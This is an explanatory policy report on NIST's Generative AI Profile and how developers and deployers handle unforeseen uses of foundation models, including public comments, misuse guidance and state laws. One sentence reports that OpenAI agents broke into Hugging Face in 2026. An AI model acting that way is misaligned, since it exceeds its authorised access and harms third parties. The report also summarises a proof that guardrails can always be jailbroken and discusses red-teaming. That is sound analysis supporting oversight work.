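MP-4.1-008 comes closest to solving the problem of unknown uses, but NIST gives no method for building the warning system and no threshold for what counts as a new domain. A rough example shows why these gaps matter. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about ranking job applicants, and a developer's detector flags 90% of those conversations and wrongly flags 1% of all others. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 real cases and 9,990 false ones, so about one alert in 12 would be genuine. That is good enough if someone reviews a sample. But if only one conversation in 100,000 is about ranking, only nine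 of about 10,000 alerts would be genuine.

A detector like this also requires somebody to have thought of ranking applicants as a possible use. To find a use that nobody has imagined, the developer needs to look for patterns across many conversations, such as a sudden rise in messages that contain incomes and previous addresses. Anthropic's monitoring tool, Clio, provides this kind of aggregate view, but Rao and colleagues point out that Clio can't definitively determine what users intend. A list of incomes and addresses might come from someone ranking applicants or from someone writing a reference for a departing tenant.

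The developer may not see the conversations. Customers often run models through their own systems, and privacy commitments to business customers may prevent logs from being shared. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that a developer learns how people use its model only if a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from customers, and passes the information on. Even a deployer can miss some use, because staff may use personal accounts. With downloadable models, there may be nobody able to monitor use.

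Under NIST's labels for the kinds of work involved, most of this falls to the deployer. The labels for MP-4.1-008, MG-3.1-003 and MG-2.3-001 do not include AI development, though a developer that hosts its own model also operates it. This is reasonable for the property company, whose managers can ask staff what they do with the model. But if 50 property companies each noticed a little ranking and considered it trivial, only the developer could see that the practice was becoming common across the housing market.

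Recording what nobody could measure (MS-1.1-009) makes the other actions easier. If the developer publishes a list of fields in which it ran no tests, a company that moves into one of them knows that MG-3.1-003 applies. Without the list, the company has to guess what "initial testing" covered. A record of why the developer judged the model safe also helps. If one reason was that a person would read every letter before sending it, that reason no longer holds when the model is used to sort applicants.

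Practitioners were still asking for help with these tasks in the spring of 2025, less than a year after NIST published the Profile. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on three workshops held that spring with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring, and one said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." They also wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds for when a deviation should trigger a review. NIST's report lists these gaps and leaves most of them for further research.

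### The mathematical argument for continuous updates

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. According to the announcement, no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning a prompt designed to get past them. The underlying work, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement.

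Vassilev models guardrails as a checker, a program C(T, p) that returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the program can verify. He assumes that everything an AI system does is computation and, at first, that prompts can be of any length and computing power is unlimited. The operator's policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence in front. He proves that for any checker there is a true statement T, concerning something the policy forbids, for which no p makes C(T, p) equal 1.

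The proof adapts a 1974 argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Take a large number n and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts a pair, and outputs that prompt.
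4. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For n = 1,000,000 that is only 20 bits, so for large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. A short program would then output a prompt that, according to a verified proof, no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept only a limited amount of text. He assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible adversarial prompts, and that the system has every algorithm that outputs strings up to the limit. This version is weaker than it looks because, in one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, so a checker that does not verify it has made no error.

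The larger gap is between the theorem and the announcement. The checker cannot verify a truth about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev moves from this result to jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a system's guardrails, in a single sentence. But a filter that refuses every prompt cannot verify those statements about program length either, and no harmful request would get past it. Showing that every useful system can be jailbroken would require a proof that no filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without also refusing too much, which the theorem does not address.

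NIST's practical advice is sensible anyway, because the record of successful attacks supports it. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update guardrails against the attacks the red teams find, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. The proof includes no estimate of how much that would be, and Vassilev writes only that updating the rules "may be effective".

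This advice concerns people who are trying to break a policy. The staff who rank applicants are not trying to, and their requests may comply with every rule the developer wrote. Continuous monitoring could still detect this use, but only if it checks for changes in how the model is used as well as for attacks.

### Responding to a new use

When an organisation discovers a new use, it has to decide whether to support, restrict or stop it. Under MG-2.3-001, NIST suggests that response plans include contact details and a notification format for organisations further down the value chain. With these, one property company can report a problem to the developer, and the developer can warn the others.

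The actions under Manage 2.4 cover switching a system off. NIST suggests setting specific deactivation criteria that match the organisation's risk tolerance (MG-2.4-004), escalating incidents that meet those criteria to whoever has authority over risk (MG-2.4-002), and giving the people affected a timeline for repairs (MG-2.4-003). The criteria can apply to one context of use as well as to the whole system. The property company could therefore stop using its system to rank applicants but still use it to draft letters, and the hospital could stop only the handover summaries. A developer would find this harder, because it would have to recognise ranking requests reliably enough to block them.

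Where people have come to depend on a use, NIST suggests testing fallbacks in advance, such as doing the work by hand (GV-6.2-006). It also lists users' emotional entanglement with a system as something to consider when retiring it. The property company's fallback is to have staff read the applications, which is easy enough if it still employs the people who used to do so.

NIST suggests that after an incident, the organisations involved should examine the causes together and record errors and near misses. When it published the Profile, there were no formal channels for reporting AI incidents, only public databases with their own criteria. In GV-4.3-002, it proposes minimum details for an incident report, such as the system, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. The list has no separate entry for what people were using the system for. A reporter could include that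 in the description, but a dedicated field would make it much easier for a developer to notice that several customers had problems with the same new use.

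## What industry and civil society objected to

NIST sought advice on the Profile twice. Organisations answered general questions in February 2024, before there was a draft, and then commented on the draft that NIST released in April. NIST's list of comments on the draft has about 80 entries, from model developers such as OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, the hospital operator Kaiser Permanente, civil rights groups and several organisations that work on catastrophic risks.

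The draft had more than 400 suggested actions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. NIST cut them to 212 and dropped the draft's most demanding feature, a set of "foundational" subcategories that it had described as the minimum for managing the risks of generative AI. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, counted more than 315 actions in that minimum. It objected that the minimum contradicted NIST's own advice to prioritise actions according to circumstances, and that small companies might not cope.

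| | Draft, April 2024 | Final Profile, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested actions | More than 400 | 212 |
| Minimum set | More than 315 "foundational" actions | None |
| Weapons risk | CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Violent content | Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Bias | Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

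SIIA largely got what it wanted on the minimum, since each organisation now chooses the actions that apply to it. The change makes it harder for customers to check suppliers. A hospital could have asked a supplier whether it had completed the foundational actions, but the final Profile has no equivalent set to ask about.

### Who answers for downstream uses

In February, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2024), which represents large technology companies, proposed dividing the work of managing AI risk by what each company controls. Developers choose the training data and run the tests, so they should manage the risks in the model and document its limits. Deployers decide what the model is for, so they should assess the risks of that use. ITI added that deployers can do this only if developers give them information such as the model's intended uses, its known limitations, how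 the developer dealt with bias and which metrics it used.

The other trade groups made similar requests. BSA (2024), which represents software companies, asked NIST to align its recommendations with each organisation's role. SIIA said the problem was NIST's task labels, because companies at every point in the value chain carry out tasks such as "Governance and Oversight". Some actions under those labels were impractical for the companies they seemed to address. For example, a system's designer could not monitor everything that happens downstream, and a company that deploys someone else's model could not document that model's data sources.

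ACT | The App Association, a group of small software companies, put the principle in terms of incentives in its *Comments of ACT* (2024), saying that whoever has the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk should have a reason to do it. ACT attached a worked example for healthcare, which defines the participants from developer to end user and matches their roles to the Framework's functions. A similar example could have helped the hospital with the summarising tool.

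All four groups wanted clearer roles, but their members might not agree on who should do a given task. ITI's division of roles makes the customer responsible for the risks of a particular use. Under ACT's principle, a small company that builds an app on someone else's model could argue that the model's developer knows more and should do more.

The Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning think tank, wanted defined duties on both sides. It distinguished first-party systems, which the developer runs itself, from third-party systems, which other companies build on the developer's model. Developers had added some safeguards to their own products, it wrote, but third-party products had few or no safety requirements. It proposed that developers:

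- keep inputs and outputs for a period agreed across the industry
- turn on content filters by default, and ask customers to justify switching them off
- investigate violations and cut off customers who break the rules.

Deployers would have to disclose which model they use and let users report problems both to them and to the developer.

These duties would address unknown uses better than ITI's division would. A developer that keeps records of requests and receives complaints from its customers' users might notice that property companies are using its model to rank applicants. SIIA's point about monitoring is much weaker when every request passes through the developer's servers. But the hospital would then have to let another company store its patients' records, and many hospitals would refuse.

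NIST adopted neither division. It kept the task labels and the draft's statement that actions relevant to developers may not be relevant to deployers. SIIA had quoted that statement to show that the tables did not carry out NIST's intention. NIST's announcement of the final Profile, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, describes all the actions as steps "that developers can take", although many make sense only for a deployer. NIST still listed the division of responsibility as future work after its incident workshop in 2026.

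### Whether to start from the technology or from its uses

The executive order told NIST to write a generative AI companion to its risk guidance. ITI asked NIST to set out the risks unique to generative AI and the outcomes organisations should achieve in managing them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) objected to separate guidance for generative AI, which it regards as one kind of AI among others. It worried that such guidance would lead companies to neglect the basic work of risk management. It compared a system built to scan CVs with a foundation model. The CV scanner has a high risk of contributing to job discrimination and a low risk of encouraging self-harm, while both risks are unknown for a foundation model considered in the abstract.

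CDT therefore wanted NIST to study what people do with these models, including how deployers adapt them for hiring or healthcare and whether the developer's safeguards still work afterwards. The results would go into a classification of harms, each with a "menu" of measures against it. CDT accepted that nobody can define every harm in advance, but thought the classification would keep companies from overlooking the obvious ones. It also warned against ranking harms mainly by the number of people affected, because companies would then underinvest in addressing harms to small and already disadvantaged groups.

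The Center for American Progress suggested using an existing list of uses. Draft guidance from the White House budget office named 22 categories of government use that agencies should presume to affect people's safety or rights, including critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A developer could work through such a list without knowing who its customers will be.

EPIC (2024) also wanted NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of those in the Framework, because data minimisation, impact assessments and red-teaming work for many kinds of AI. SIIA, an industry group, asked for much the same thing. It said that all of the draft's 12 risks except environmental harm fitted under the Framework's existing characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and privacy. The Center for AI Policy wrote in *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* that NIST had "missed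 the mark" in the section on risks.

*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2024) is mainly about copyright, but its argument also applies to models whose uses are not known in advance. A company that infringes copyright pays for it and can estimate how much, while most of the other harms in the Profile fall on other people. Garcia therefore expected companies to focus too much on copyright, and thought this could make other risks worse, since a model trained on a narrower range of text may be more biased. By the same reasoning, a developer that is unsure how people will use its model has more reason to guard against lawsuits from publishers than against unfair treatment of people looking for a flat.

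Starting from the technology is still reasonable, because a developer can reduce confabulation or leaks of personal data before it has any customers, and a list of uses will always leave some out. But the 12 risks mainly help a developer decide what to test for, and offer little guidance on which settings to test in. A developer also needs a list of settings in which mistakes do serious damage, which CDT and the Center for American Progress requested.

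NIST kept its 12 risks and added no such list, but it made smaller concessions. For each risk, the final Profile names the characteristics of trustworthy AI that it affects, which partly meets SIIA's request. NIST also writes that organisations may tailor their measurements to a system's architecture, training methods, level of access and use, which is close to the list in SIIA's letter. Garcia had objected to an action that told companies to use licensed or open-source training data, because neither label determines whether a use is lawful. In the final version, NIST suggests checking whether the use complies with the law. In 2026, civil rights groups were still making CDT's argument when they asked for benchmarks on housing and lending.

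### Whether some capabilities are dangerous in almost any context

CDT's comparison works for discrimination and self-harm, but less well for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because that ability is dangerous in almost any setting. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, had raised this concern in February 2024, writing that dual-use foundation models might have dangerous capabilities and pose severe risks to society.

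In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of AI systems more capable than people, proposed adding misalignment as a new risk category. A system is misaligned when its objectives or behaviour do not match human values, intentions or expectations. A misaligned model could cause trouble in a hospital, a property company or anywhere else, so a developer would have to look for this risk in the model itself.

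NIST declined to add it. The final Profile covers risks for which there was already empirical evidence and leaves out "speculative risks" that may arise in more advanced systems. This is a reasonable way to keep voluntary guidance short enough to use, but a poor rule for harms so severe that nobody should wait for the first example. NIST also did not apply the rule strictly, since its entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons begins with what generative AI may do "in the future".

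On biological weapons, NIST reported that language models had provided "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine. It cited two experiments from early 2024. At RAND, a research organisation, small teams spent seven weeks planning an attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI asked 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology, to complete tasks on creating a biological threat. Those with access to GPT-4 did slightly better, but again the difference was not significant. Experiments of this size can miss a real effect, and neither could show what later models would do.

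NIST limited the finding to models available at the time and added that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. The final version also widened the category by adding "design capabilities" to the draft definition, which covered access to dangerous information, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024). NIST discusses specialised tools for designing molecules, which may help in ways that a chatbot cannot.

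Evidence published since then has been mixed. In April 2025 the biosecurity group SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The following month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July.

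Language models seem to have helped less with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. About 5% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet, so the main measure showed no sign of a benefit. The group with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial supports NIST's point about physical skills, but the models it used are now more than a year old, so the result may not hold today.

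"Minimal assistance" is therefore an outdated description of the dangerous biological knowledge in language models, and whether it describes what they enable people to do is unproven. Misalignment has also become less speculative, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 behaved in ways their developer had not intended. NIST wrote in 2024 that it would add risks as evidence appeared, but it has not changed the Profile.

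### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

On the day it published the final Profile, NIST also released a draft that deals with dangerous capabilities more directly. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), or AI 800-1, covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop a model, because they have the most control over its capabilities, its safeguards and how others access it.

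The institute acknowledged that the breadth of these models makes misuse hard to anticipate. Its method does not require a list of every use:

1. The developer writes threat profiles. Each one names a type of attacker, a harmful task and the capability that the attacker would need from the model.
2. It estimates how much damage a successful attack would do, how often people might attempt it, and how much the model would add to the tools they already have.
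3. Before training the model, it predicts the dangerous capabilities by comparing the planned model with existing ones.
4. It sets a threshold of unacceptable risk for each profile, and plans its security and safeguards to stay below it.

A developer can do all this without any customers, which makes AI 800-1 more practical than the Profile for the risks it covers. But it covers only some risks, and the first draft expressly left out bias, discrimination and hallucination. A threat profile would not include the hospital's hurried handovers or the ranking of applicants for flats, because neither involves an attacker.

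SIIA replied that managing misuse was not the developer's job alone and asked for guidance covering the whole value chain. It also wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" if the technical methods for carrying them out did not yet exist, and to allow for differences between models, such as how openly a developer releases them.

EPIC objected to the guidance's scope in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), arguing that any guidance on misuse should cover bias and privacy because attackers can exploit both. Someone might deliberately introduce bias into a model used in financial services to disrupt markets, or extract personal data that the model absorbed in training. This is a good argument for including attacks that use bias, but it does not apply to the more common case in which a biased model treats people unfairly without anyone intending it.

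The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), accommodated SIIA more than EPIC. It still concentrates on initial developers, but a new section describes what others can do, including cloud providers, app stores, deployers and users. The institute concedes in a footnote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science. It also made explicit that the guidance concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, and added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. The guidance still does not cover accidental harm.

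Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and by early December 2026 there was no sign of a final version. Developers can still use the draft, but they cannot present it as final NIST guidance.

### The Berkeley profile

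Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, addressed the division of work that NIST had avoided. In January 2025 Barrett, Newman and colleagues published version 1.1 of their own profile of the Framework for general-purpose AI and foundation models, which has no official standing. They wrote it mainly for upstream developers, the companies that train the models others build on, and it covers more than deliberate misuse.

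Under Govern 2.1, which in NIST's version concerns roles within one organisation, they ask a developer to take on the risk management tasks for which it has substantially better information or abilities than others in the value chain. This resembles ACT's principle, but it assigns tasks to the developer. The developer would check how many customers use a model to rank applicants, while the hospital would still measure how many errors its doctors catch. The weakness is that each company judges its own abilities, and some will benefit from underrating them.

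Before release, the developer also sets thresholds for unacceptable risk (Map 1.5) and considers whether the model could contribute to severe or catastrophic harm, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse (Map 5.1). It then uses the answers to decide whether to go ahead. NIST suggests thresholds too, but leaves more of the choice of risks to each organisation. Neither step will reveal a use that nobody has thought of, but both make it harder for a developer to treat ignorance of its customers as a reason not to examine the model.

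### The legal weight of voluntary guidance

The Center for American Progress told NIST that voluntary frameworks were no substitute for regulation, and EPIC asked for incentives and accountability to go with them. SIIA, by contrast, worried that unrealistic recommendations could expose companies to legal risk. State legislatures have since given NIST's guidance some legal force by protecting companies that follow it.

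Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered a defence to a company that discovered and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the Framework or a comparable standard. The act concerned discrimination in important decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. It required developers to guard against foreseeable risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of their systems, which would have excluded many uses that a developer cannot predict. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and appears to have replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that lacks the defence and is due to take effect in January 2027.

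Texas still gives companies a defence. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with the latest version of the Profile, which the statute names, or another recognised framework.

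For a developer that cannot foresee uses, the more important clause is the one that exempts a company from liability when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. Most of the prohibitions also require intent. If a property company used a general-purpose model to discriminate against tenants on purpose, the developer would probably not be liable under this law, whether or not it had followed any of NIST's advice. The law therefore gives developers little extra reason to look for unexpected uses.

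The defence is more useful to a company that discovers its own violation, but it is unclear what substantial compliance with 212 optional actions would involve. A court could have measured compliance against the draft's foundational actions. Without them, a company's best evidence is probably a record, made at the time, of which actions it considered, which it took and why it left out the rest.
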